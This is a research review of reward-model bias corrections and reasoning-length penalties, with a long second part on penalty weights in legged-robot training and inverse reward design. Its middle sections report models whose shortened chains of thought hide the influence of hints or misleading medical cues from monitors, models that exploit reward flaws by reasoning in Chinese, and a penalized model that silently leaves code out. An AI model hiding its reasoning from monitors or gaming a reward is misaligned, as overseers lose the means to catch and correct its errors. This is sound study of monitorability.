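Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test set fixed, and changes only the starting model. The table shows the four cases for β = 1. In the paper, the third case's correlation with quality can be any small positive number, and the table uses 0.25.

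| Length and confidence, correlation | Length and quality, correlation | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations in the table describe the starting models' answers. In the test set, the three features are uncorrelated. The test set and the reward are the same in all four cases, so the test scores are too. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer, because the test answers carry no information about the starting model's habits.

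In the two middle cases confidence falls, which most people would welcome. The paper counts any change in another unwanted feature as "substitution", even a decrease, so the term is broader than it sounds. The proof still holds, because with a correlation of −0.5 instead of 0.5, confidence would rise and the test scores would be identical.

The proof assumes that the test answers come from somewhere other than the starting model, which is usually true of public benchmarks for reward models. A developer who samples the answers from the starting model and knows β can estimate what training will produce by weighting each answer by exp(score ÷ β). The shares in the three-answer example come from this calculation. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes, because the sample will contain few or none of them.

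The proof also shows only that all four outcomes are possible, not how common each one is. It takes the list of unwanted features as given, although preference data can't fully determine which features people value for their own sake. Some features are also directly limited by length. A very short answer has no room for twenty exclamation marks, so a length penalty will reduce their number however the reward model scores them.

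Lamparth and colleagues re-tested other researchers' length correction, which fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On a set of general instructions, the correction cut the average absolute correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But these correlations pool answers to different questions, whereas training compares answers to the same question.

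Among answers to the same question, the four newest reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and in three of them the link with length was stronger than before. On grade-school maths problems, all five favoured longer answers. When the team used the corrected scores to pick the best of several maths answers, accuracy fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. On the general instructions, the answers picked were worse than before for two reward models and better for two.

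### What a developer would need to measure

Lamparth and colleagues propose measuring the answers that the corrected reward produces. The developer can train a model briefly with that reward, or generate several answers to each question and keep the highest-scoring one. The developer should then report changes in correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers recommend repeating this with at least two starting models from different families, since the starting model can determine the outcome.

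They also recommend reporting the spread of the reward scores before and after the correction. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β, but a test of ranking would not detect the change because the answers stay in the same order.

If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them gives better quality than no correction, the original was too strong. If none does, the correction removed something useful, and weakening it can't fix that.

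These measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart, according to a second theorem in the paper. The theorem follows almost directly from the paper's definitions of the outcomes, and the hard part in practice is measuring true quality. The team also warns that a clean result covers only the features measured. A model whose confidence and flattery have not changed could still have changed in another way.

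The team surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out a side effect of this kind. For five of them, quality fell in at least one setting. Two of these five results came from the team's own re-tests. One of those re-tests was of Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a wordiness direction from the reward model, although quality still improved for four of the five reward models. For another twelve corrections, the quality of the optimized model's answers was measured and rose, but too little was reported about their other features. For the remaining thirteen, the quality of the optimized model's answers was not measured.

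The survey shows a gap in the evidence, not 30 failures. For example, *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that its method, which puts most of the penalty on the least useful reasoning steps, cut length by 64.3% and raised accuracy by 5.7%. Those figures show that shortening a model's reasoning need not reduce accuracy, but they don't show whether the model's confidence or any other trait changed.

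### Shortcuts in reasoning

When a rule checks the answers instead of a reward model that favors confident answers, the side effects may differ. In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects in Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model with 4 billion parameters, which they trained on about 2,400 maths problems. They used Arora and Zanette's reward, which gives a correct answer 1 point and subtracts up to α if the answer is long.

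With α at 0.4, the model's accuracy on competition maths held up, but it began to take shortcuts elsewhere. In one task, it had to count the spelling mistakes in a text of 2,500 tokens that contained only one, "independant". Before training, it recited the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After training, it was right 84% of the time, and in half of its wrong answers it had checked whole paragraphs at a time and reported no mistakes. With 100 attempts by each model, the drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, so it is probably real. The penalized model went back to checking every word when prompted to work step by step, so it had not lost the ability.

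Another task asked the model to move one function out of a block of code and return the whole program. A more heavily penalized version of the model often made the change correctly but stopped copying the rest of the program too early. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later part also needed editing, the model's performance recovered fully. They concluded that it still did the essential work and skipped only the copying. However, the missing functions could break the program for a user who asked for a complete one. A second language model that read the chain of thought couldn't detect the decision to leave them out.

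The penalty also made curt refusals of requests involving fraud and deception more common in all three models tested, and refusals with an explanation rarer, while the overall compliance rate barely changed. On 100 ordinary chat requests, a judge found no clear change in false statements, confusion, tone or the amount of information.

Arora and Zanette's results also suggest that easy tasks are most at risk of losing accuracy. Compared with the same training without a penalty, α = 0.2 cut their larger model's responses to grade-school problems from 1,346 tokens to 249 and its accuracy from 93.6% to 88.9%. On the much harder AIME problems, responses shrank by only about a fifth, and accuracy barely changed. The formula protects long solutions to hard problems but not the checking steps that occasionally catch errors on easy ones.

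### Does shorter reasoning hide more?

People who oversee a model may read its chain of thought to find out why it gave an answer. This works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects what caused the answer. One test is to ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should include it.

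Arora and Zanette found that their length penalty made models acknowledge hints less often. The two researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found the opposite, using 5,000 questions and three models. The shorter a model's maths reasoning had become, the more often it acknowledged the hint.

The two studies defined acknowledgement differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor". The later researchers used a language model as a judge, which counted only reasoning that relied on the hint to reach the answer. If a model writes that the professor favours A but that it should work the problem out for itself, the keyword search counts this as acknowledgement but the judge does not.

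The later researchers checked this explanation on the models Arora and Zanette had released. When they tested for mentions, they reproduced the earlier results within the margin of error for all but one model. Under the stricter test, the same models acknowledged the hint more often as the penalty grew. The rates also depended heavily on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt.

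Both findings can be true at once, because mentions of a hint can fall while open reliance on it rises. In an invented example, 100 answers switch to the hinted option. Before training, 60 of the chains of thought mention the professor, and 20 of those rely on the professor's view. After training, 45 mention the professor, and 30 of those rely on that view. Open reliance is the better measure for someone who wants to know why the model chose A, though a bare mention is also useful to someone who only wants to know that a hint was present.

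The researchers could not explain why the penalized model acknowledged relying on the hint more often. Shorter responses were more likely to acknowledge the hint even before training, but about 59% of the increase remained after the researchers accounted for this. When asked directly, the penalized model was also more likely to acknowledge having used the hint. But both measures include only answers that switched to the hinted option, and training may change which answers those are.

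A larger comparison suggests that the effect depends on why people read the reasoning. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with three kinds of length pressure: a fixed cutoff, a target length set in the prompt, and the Kimi penalty, which compares responses to the same problem. They tested three target lengths, which made 15 combinations in all.

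Their measure of faithfulness is how well the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question:

gain = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer predicts 70% of answers without the reasoning and 80% with it, the gain is one third, because the reasoning eliminates a third of the observer's errors. Length training lowered the gain significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. In Olmo3-7B, a target length cut the reasoning by about 70% and lowered the gain from 38.4% to around 21%. But the Kimi penalty cut the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%.

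Most of the losses came from less consistent answers rather than from missing explanations. Before length training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and it cited glucose in its reasoning as the deciding factor. After training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of its attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. It still cited glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably, and the gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Because the explanation had barely changed, a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it had become a worse guide to the model's decisions.

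Lewis-Lim and colleagues also scored monitorability from 0 to 1. Monitorability is whether a second model that reads only the reasoning can tell that something in the prompt changed the answer. When the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, no length-trained model scored more than 0.08 below the model it was trained from, although some of their reasoning was up to 70% shorter.

Misleading cues in medical questions were harder to detect after heavy compression. With a target of 512 tokens, the score fell by more than 0.2 in all three models, and in Qwen3-4B it fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Most other combinations lost 0.1 or less. In Qwen3-8B, the monitor classified the reasoning as ignoring the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% before training. In Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument,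 as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma", rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count these responses as acknowledging the cue, although they hide its influence.

The 512-token results conflict with the finding that shorter reasoning relies on hints more openly, even though both experiments included a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The kind of penalty may explain the difference. A target length applies to both right and wrong answers, and it is still in the prompt when the model is tested. The penalty in the hint experiment only made shorter correct answers score higher than longer correct ones. Neither team compared the two penalties on the same test, so this explanation is a guess.

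Monitorability fell more when training shortened a model's reasoning more relative to its original length. Absolute length does not explain the losses. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B trained with a fixed limit, but its monitorability on the medical questions was 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) found that penalizing reasoning above a fixed length made models harder to monitor in simple artificial tasks. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found no consistent effect from a penalty on the number of words, but their models learned to reason in Chinese while exploiting flaws in the reward. Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by looking for spaces would have counted very few, and the penalty would have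 been small.

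## How well do penalty weights carry over to other gaits, robots and terrain?

Many robot teams start from another team's reward, which probably explains why five of them use the same tiny weight on joint acceleration. Weights tuned for one robot and one gait can fail elsewhere in three ways. The preference behind a penalty may no longer apply; for example, penalizing bouncing makes no sense for a robot meant to bound. The preference may still apply but require a different weight, because a heavy robot needs more torque than a light one to take the same step. Or the weight may suit the finished gait but be so high early in training that the robot never learns to walk.

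### Wishes that belong to one gait

In *SayTap*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a controller for the four-legged Unitree A1 that takes instructions in plain language. A language model turns each instruction into a chart of which feet should touch the ground at each moment, and the trained policy follows the chart. The robot learned to trot, pace (the two feet on one side land together), bound (the front pair lands, then the rear pair), and stand on three or four legs.

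Tang and colleagues penalise the squared vertical speed of the body with a weight of 2 and its squared rate of roll and pitch with a weight of 0.05. They switch off both penalties when the robot bounds, because a bounding body has to rise and pitch. With the penalties on, a robot that rose at 0.5 metres per second while pitching at 2 radians per second would lose 0.7 points, and following the commanded speed earns at most 1. A robot that trotted when told to bound would lose only about 0.5 points, for having about half its feet in the wrong state at any moment.

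Tang and colleagues list both terms as aids to sim-to-real transfer. But when they first trained the robot only to follow speed commands, it seemed to learn only to trot, and they suspected that the reward design in the software libraries was the cause. A trot keeps the body fairly level, so penalties that seem to encourage only a steady body may also influence which gait the robot learns.

Larger changes in gait need larger changes in the reward. In *MoE-Loco*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one policy to make a Unitree Go2 walk on four legs or, on command, on its hind legs. The command also switches the reward. The table shows some of the weights, without their signs.

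| Term | On four legs | On two legs |
|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed (reward) | 7.0 | 3.0, only when nearly upright |
| Holding the body upright on the hind legs (reward) | none | 1.0 |
| Raising the body (reward) | none | 0.8 |
| Leaving a target body height | 0.1 | none |
| Roll and pitch rate | 0.2 | none |
| Rear hips away from default | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Action rate | none | 0.03 |
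| Joint speed | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Joint acceleration | 0.000002 | 0.000003 |
| Torque above the motor's limit | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The terms that protect the motors hardly change, while the posture terms change a great deal.

Changing the terrain required less rewriting of the reward. The same four-legged reward covers bars, pits, stairs, slopes and barriers that the robot must crawl under, some only 22 centimetres off the ground. In simulation the policy succeeded in 68% of attempts on stairs and in at least 89% on each of the other obstacles. The penalty on body height carries over because it is too weak to prevent crawling. At a weight of 0.1, a body 10 centimetres from its target height loses 0.001 points, while tracking earns up to 7.

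Harder terrain calls for new terms. *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026) keeps a standard walking reward and adds penalties for stepping outside the stairs or into the vertical face of a step, and rewards for landing on each tread in order or on top of a stepping stone. Each training configuration gives zero weight to the terms it doesn't need. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) changed the task reward itself, because a policy trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tended to stop in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. The new version rewards any speed within a loose range, so the robot can slow down to climb without losing reward.

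### The same wish at a different rate

*Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) trains a single controller for eight four-legged robots. It uses the unchanged rewards from Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's simulation software, which has default weights for each robot. The table covers seven of them. The ANYmals and the B2 are large, and the A1, Go1 and Go2 are small.

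| Term | ANYmal-B, C and D | A1, Go1 and Go2 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the commanded speed (reward) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Torque | 0.000025 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |
| Body tilt | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Vertical speed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Roll and pitch rate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Joint acceleration | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 | 0.00000025 |
| Action rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The torque weight varies tenfold. The owners of all these robots want cool, lightly loaded motors, but a newton-metre is a bigger effort for a small machine, which explains much of the variation. If a Go1 applies 10 newton-metres at each of its twelve joints, the penalty is 0.24 points, or 16% of the maximum speed reward. An ANYmal loses the same 16% at about 23 newton-metres per joint. With the Go1's penalty weight, it would lose 1.27 points at that torque, more than it could earn by following the commanded speed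 perfectly. A Go1 with the ANYmal's penalty weight would lose only 2% of its speed reward, and the term would hardly matter.

Size does not explain the tilt weights in the same way, because tilt angle does not scale with a robot's size. Relative to the speed reward, the large robots lose three times as much as the small ones for the same tilt. Perhaps someone worried more about a heavy robot falling over, or perhaps different people tuned the weights. Even the rows with identical weights differ relative to the speed reward. The small robots can earn 1.5 points for speed, so a weight of 0.01 on the action rate is a third smaller for them by that measure.

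The weights in the table differ, but this doesn't show that they have to, because the study never trained an ANYmal with a Go1's weights. The identical rows don't prove that those terms carry over either, since other weights may never have been tried.

The eighth robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, uses different reward terms and formulas and earns about 350 points per attempt, versus about 25 for the ANYmal-D. To stop Spot from dominating the training, the study divides each robot's reward by a running estimate of the spread in its returns. This balances the robots' influence on training, but each robot keeps the relative weights from its own default reward.

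Designers can instead write the terms so that one set of weights fits more robots. A sum over joints grows with the number of joints, so *PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) divides joint penalties by the number of powered joints and foot terms by the number of legs. It trains one policy for robots with two, three and four legs. Without this normalization, the average termination rate rose from 0.03% to 1.56%, and the gap between robots grew from 0.06 to 4.65 percentage points. The average return fell from 5.02 to 1.11, but the termination rates are the safer comparison because normalization can change the scale of the return.

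Bohlinger and Peters do much the same across many body shapes. Their action-rate weight of 3.0 is smaller than it looks because it multiplies an average over the joints. On a robot with twelve joints, it equals a weight of 0.25 on the usual sum. Averaging corrects for how many joints a robot has, but not for how much torque each one exerts. The Go1 and the ANYmal both have twelve joints, so averaging would not change the gap between their torque penalties.

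The right penalty weight can also vary on a single robot. Liang and colleagues found that a fixed energy weight failed outside a narrow range of speeds.

### Penalties that arrive too early

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) records more than 70 training runs on one simulated four-legged robot, the DHAV1. The two researchers set the broad goals, and a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude chose most of the settings, launched the runs and read the logs.

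In one early run, the agent set weights of 10 on body height, 10 on tilt and 0.1 on contact force. Every attempt ended with the robot's body on the ground, and the average reward was −0.85. When penalties exceed rewards, falling at once can score highest. If a robot early in training earns 0.5 points per step and loses 0.8, 1,000 steps of clumsy walking score −300, while falling after 10 steps scores −3.

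The agent later went back to a weight of 10 for both height and tilt, and this time the robot walked well, lasting the full time in 97.7% of attempts with an average speed error of 0.266 metres per second. By then the weight on following speed was 7, and the later runs used only 0.01 or 0.02 for contact force. Contact force was still the largest penalty in the best run, at about 0.4 points. At the early weight of 0.1, the same forces would have been penalised by between 2 and 4 points, against about 8.7 earned for speed and turning. So a weight of 10 on posture was not too high in itself, and the contact penalty may have contributed more to the earlier poor results.

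Khandelwal and Gupta report that stability penalties improved tracking up to a weight of 10 and became destructive at 12. The best settings reached an error of 0.263 metres per second, only a few thousandths lower than the error of about 0.27 in a run with weaker stability penalties. Repeats of the best settings gave the same error each time, which suggests that they shared a random seed. If so, they are little help in estimating how much the error varies by chance. The simulator also froze in many runs, so a failure at any one setting is hard to interpret. The results cover only one robot, tested only in simulation, so neither 10 nor 12 can be assumed to carry over to other robots or to hardware.

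When the agent raised the weights on speed and turning from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, the total reward rose from 153.4 to 174.1, but the speed error worsened from 0.263 to 0.282. Both weights rose by about 14% and the total reward by 13.5%, so the larger weights account for nearly all of the apparent progress.

Raising the tracking weights made tracking worse, which could not happen if training always found the best policy. The difference may be due to chance. Alternatively, the posture penalties may have been helping the robot learn, and raising the tracking weights made them relatively weaker. Khandelwal and Gupta suggest that these penalties keep the robot in a stance from which it can follow commands accurately.

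### Why trainers raise penalties gradually

Trainers can start with weak penalties and strengthen them as the robot improves, so that it doesn't learn early on to just stand still or fall. Watanabe and colleagues did this with their quiet robot dog. Seo and colleagues tie the increase to the length of the robot's attempts, and report that this makes exploration considerably simpler.

*Hold My Beer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a humanoid to walk while holding a full cup steady, and multiplies every negative reward term by a scale that starts at 0.5. The scale grows by 0.01% per update once attempts last more than 2.1 seconds, up to a maximum of 1. It shrinks by 0.01% per update while attempts last less than 0.4 seconds, so the penalties ease off if the robot starts falling again. Getting from 0.5 to 1 takes at least 6,900 updates.

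*GeCCo* (2025), a controller that follows commanded sequences of contacts, starts some of its penalties at zero and strengthens them with each level of difficulty. The robot moves up a level when it completes at least 10 stages in an attempt and down when it completes fewer than 5. Oh and colleagues instead use a formula that doesn't depend on the robot's performance. At each update, a difficulty factor c between 0 and 1 becomes c^γ, with γ below 1. If γ were 0.5, a factor of 0.01 would grow to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75 over four updates.

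Introducing a penalty gradually does not help if its final weight is too high. In *Hold My Beer*, when one policy controlled the whole body and the penalty for a shaky hand dominated, the robot did not even stay standing throughout. The team solved this with two policies, one for the arms and one for the legs and waist, each with its own reward. The lower-body policy could then learn to walk without being penalized whenever the cup shook.

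Because of these schedules, a published weight is often only the value at the end of training. If a team copies the weight without the schedule, its robot may collapse, and the team may wrongly conclude that the weight doesn't suit the robot.

### Rewards that did carry over

Some rewards transfer between robots with little or no adjustment. Seo and colleagues designed their short reward to be nearly identical for the G1 and the T1, and it worked with three learning algorithms. *Hold My Beer* used its reward on the same two humanoids without retuning for the second, and the T1 was steadier with its controller than with the manufacturer's. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) used one reward to teach seven small humanoids, weighing 2.8 to 7.9 kilograms, to stand up after a fall.

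These results fit the Isaac Lab table better than they first appear to. The torque weight varied most in that table, and the reward that Seo and colleagues used has no torque term. It penalizes angles and changes in commands, which mean much the same on a large robot as on a small one. The G1 and T1 are also similar in size.

The best evidence on whether penalties carry over to new tasks on the same robot comes from *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, a program is trained without any task reward and learns a whole family of policies. When it is later given a reward, it selects a suitable policy without further training. The designers therefore have to choose the penalties before they know the task. This study used the same weights of 0.00000025 on joint acceleration, 0.1 on action rate and 0.1 on foot slip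 for 17 tasks of following a velocity and for others of holding the body at an angle. A real Go2 could walk forward with its body pitched at 15 degrees.

None of the three terms concerns posture. The penalty's use across many tasks depends on this omission, since a tilt penalty would have worked against half of them.

The shared penalty was also introduced too early. When the robot explored at random, adding the penalty stopped it from dragging its feet but made it much worse at the tasks. The team hypothesised that standing still incurred the smallest penalty, so the robot tried fewer things. They kept the penalty unchanged but directed exploration towards behaviour the robot had rarely produced. The robot then did better than every alternative they tested on the velocity tasks, and still slipped far less than it did without the penalty.

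### What a controlled test would need

None of these successes was compared with a reward tuned for the new setting. Nobody trained the T1 with weights tuned for it, for example, so we don't know whether a custom reward would have worked better.

A proper test would take two robots with separately tuned rewards and swap their weights, keeping the formulas, learning algorithm, training time and network the same. Huang and colleagues raised success on their mixed obstacle course from 57% to 88% by changing only the network's structure, so poor results from a weak network could easily be blamed on the weights. Each combination needs several random seeds. The test should measure speed error, falls, power in watts, motor temperature and slip in centimetres, and have people rate the gait without knowing which reward produced it. It can't rely on total reward, as the DHAV1 record shows.

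When a borrowed weight fails, three more training runs would help to find out why. The first removes the penalty term. If the robot then does the new task well and nobody objects to how it moves, the preference behind the term did not apply. The second rescales the weight to the new robot, for example by dividing each torque by what that joint needs to hold the robot up. If that restores good walking, the borrowed weight set the wrong trade-off between the penalty and the task reward. The third keeps the borrowed weight but phases it in slowly. If the robot now learns, the weight was right but had been introduced too quickly.

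## How much do the chosen penalties reveal about what designers want?

A designer may penalize rapid changes in a robot's commands for different reasons. She may want the robot to move smoothly. She may have noticed that a jittery policy fails on the hardware, because the real motors lag behind commands that the simulated motors follow at once. Or training may go better with the penalty. Only the first reason tells us how she wants the robot to move, and reward tables seldom include the reason for a term.

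### Would the penalty survive in a perfect simulator?

In *SayTap*, Tang and colleagues label each of their eight reward terms with its purpose. Three are labelled "Task Reward" and cover speed, turning and putting the right feet down at the right time. The table lists the other five, without their signs. Its last column gives a judgement about whether anyone would still want the term if the simulator matched the real robot exactly.

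| Term | Label in *SayTap* | Weight | Wanted in a perfect simulator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action rate | Sim-to-Real | 0.005 | Probably, for less wear and noise |
| Roll and pitch rate | Sim-to-Real | 0.05 | Sometimes, to steady a load or camera |
| Vertical speed of the body | Sim-to-Real | 2 | Sometimes, for the same reason |
| Thighs or calves hitting something | Natural Motion | 1 | Yes, to avoid damage |
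| Hips away from the default pose | Natural Motion | 0.03 | Yes, if people dislike splayed legs |

The labels don't cleanly separate wishes from repairs. Elsewhere in the paper, Tang and colleagues write that the terms that steady the body both shrink the gap between simulation and reality and "produce natural looking gaits". They describe the action-rate penalty as a way to smooth the real robot's movement, which is as much a wish as a repair. But they switch off the two body-motion penalties when the robot bounds, so they did not want a steady body in every gait.

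Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (*Towards bridging the gap*, 2025) came close to testing this question. They recorded a robot's legs swinging in the air, then adjusted the simulator until the simulated legs moved the same way. For a robot with twelve joints, they fitted 49 numbers: each joint's inertia, damping, friction and angle offset, plus one delay for the whole robot. They credit this fit with letting them use only four reward terms: following the commanded velocity, energy, collisions and foot speed at touchdown. They added the touchdown term to limit gear wear and noise.

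Most of the remaining penalties are ones a robot's owner might ask for. The reward has no action-rate penalty, although most other short rewards keep one. Policies trained this way ran on real robots, and the large four-legged ANYmal used 32% less energy per metre than with earlier methods. Bjelonic and colleagues say that designers with a poor simulator often adjust the reward repeatedly to correct differences they see on the real robot. Many of the missing terms may have begun as such corrections.

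The better simulator is only part of the explanation, however. Fu and colleagues found that an energy term can reduce slipping and strain by itself. Bjelonic and colleagues also moved some of the joint protection into the controller, which stops pushing a joint towards the end of its range.

Terms that help the robot learn would be needed even with a perfect simulator. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues (2026), in *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding*, trained a four-legged and a two-legged robot to reach a goal across difficult terrain. Their main reward is given only in the last four seconds of an attempt, for being near the goal. They added a smaller reward for moving roughly towards the goal, to help the robot explore. If training always found the best policy, they could probably drop this smaller reward.

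A designer could test whether a penalty is only a learning aid by removing it late in training. If the gait stays the same, the penalty was probably needed only to find that gait. If the gait changes, the penalty was suppressing behaviour that the rest of the reward favours, but the designer would still have to decide whether the penalty expressed a preference or corrected a flaw in the training setup.

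### Is a motor limit a preference?

A motor limit that physics enforces is a fact about the hardware rather than a preference. If a motor can deliver at most 45 newton-metres, nobody gives anything up by staying below 46, so the penalty's weight doesn't express a trade-off. Zhang, Klemm and colleagues list their penalties on joint angles, speeds and torques near the motors' limits under the heading "Simulation Fidelity", because the simulation can become unrealistic there.

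A motor can run hot for a while, so the weight on a torque penalty reflects a choice about how much heat and wear to accept. One owner may accept a shorter motor life in return for speed, and another may not.

The heat penalty that Ségas and colleagues used reveals little about how the owner wants the robot to move. The owner wants a robot that keeps working, and the penalty stands in for that part of the task because a training episode is too short for the motors to overheat. A wish for quiet steps is a clearer case of a preference about behaviour, because people would want quiet steps even if motors were free and never broke.

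### Inferring the wish from the reward

Inverse reward design is a way to reason about designers' wishes when nobody has recorded them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a designer who has a true reward in mind but can't write it down exactly. She picks a proxy reward from a set of candidates, and a robot trains on it. An observer who sees only the proxy can work backwards from it to reason about the true reward.

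First, for each candidate proxy, the observer works out how a robot trained on it would behave in the training environment. This gives an average amount of each feature, such as distance covered or time spent on grass.

Second, the observer supposes that the designer has a particular true reward and uses it to score each of these behaviours. The score is w\* · φ(w̃), where w\* is the list of true weights and φ(w̃) is the list of average features under proxy w̃. To calculate it, the observer multiplies each average feature by its true weight and adds up the results.

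Third, the observer assumes that the designer tends to choose proxies with high scores:

P(w̃ given w\*) = exp(β w\* · φ(w̃)) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all candidate proxies)

β measures how rational the designer is. At zero she picks at random, and at very high values she always picks one of the best options. Researchers use the same kind of formula for other evidence about people's wishes, including demonstrations, corrections and presses of a stop button, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) describes.

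Fourth, the observer repeats this for every true reward the designer might have, multiplies each result by that reward's prior probability, and rescales the products so they add up to one.

In this calculation, a printed weight matters only through the behaviour it produces. In the example of gaits A, B and C, any energy weight between about 0.006 and 0.95 makes B the best gait, so a perfectly rational designer who wants B could print any number in that range. A printed weight of 0.01 is therefore equally strong evidence for a true exchange rate of 0.5 as for one of 0.01.

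Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map also contained 5% lava, which the proxy reward did not cover. The robot considered many possible true rewards that fitted the proxy and planned for the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a robot that optimized the proxy as written, even when it had no direct signal for lava. The same caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold.

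### A worked example with quiet steps

Suppose an observer thinks a designer is equally likely to care about quiet steps or to be indifferent to them. The designer can train the robot with or without a penalty on foot impacts. The penalty raises the true return from 6 to 9 for a designer who cares and leaves it unchanged for one who is indifferent. The designer's rationality β is 1.

An indifferent designer adds the penalty half the time. A designer who cares adds it with probability

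exp(9) ÷ (exp(9) + exp(6)) = 0.95

If the observer sees the penalty, the probability that the designer cares rises modestly, from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or 66%. A more rational designer would hardly increase it further, because indifferent designers add the penalty half the time. Even if every designer who cared added it, the figure would be only 67%.

The result changes with the other reasons a designer might have.

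| Situation | Indifferent designer adds the penalty | Caring designer adds it | Probability that she cares, given the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 50% | 95% | 66% |
| Half of all designers copy a template that includes it | 75% | 98% | 57% |
| It also repairs a simulator fault, worth 2 points to everyone | 88% | 99% | 53% |
| It costs an indifferent designer 2 points | 12% | 95% | 89% |

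A copied penalty is weaker evidence of what a designer wants, because people who copy it include it regardless of their preferences. The evidence is weaker still if the penalty also fixes a problem, since nearly everyone then has a reason to include it. In the last row, the penalty makes the robot worse at its task, but a designer who cares about noise still gains 3 points overall. Few people who don't care about noise would accept that loss. For the same reason, DeepSeek's language-consistency reward is strong evidence of a preference.

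Leaving the penalty out is more informative than including it. When a designer leaves it out, the probability that they care falls to 9%. The probability is the same if half of designers copy the template, because only those who don't copy can leave the penalty out.

However, this assumes that she considered the penalty, since a designer who never thought about noise would also omit it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. Some of these mistakes did no harm on average, but others could be very damaging.

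### How designers choose their numbers

The formula assumes that a designer's choices roughly follow the true value of the resulting behaviour. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

In one study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning designed a reward for a small grid world. The agent has to eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The designer sets four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is fed and 0 otherwise describes the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of the participants added other rewards or penalties.

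Many of these additions changed the task. Of the 30 final rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever. Anyone who took them literally would conclude that the expert valued drinking above eating.

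Booth and colleagues think these results support inverse reward design. But the experts' mistakes had a common cause. Most of the experts (83%) judged how good each state was by itself, and only about 30% discussed how rewards add up over time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and does not allow for such systematic errors.

The experts chose some of the numbers with little thought. When setting the value for a fed but thirsty agent, one expert said, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

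The numbers also depend on the learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards for the same task and ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. With one of the rewards, agents were fed for about 13,000 steps over all of training at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error could therefore choose quite different numbers after changing the discount factor, even if she still wants the same thing.

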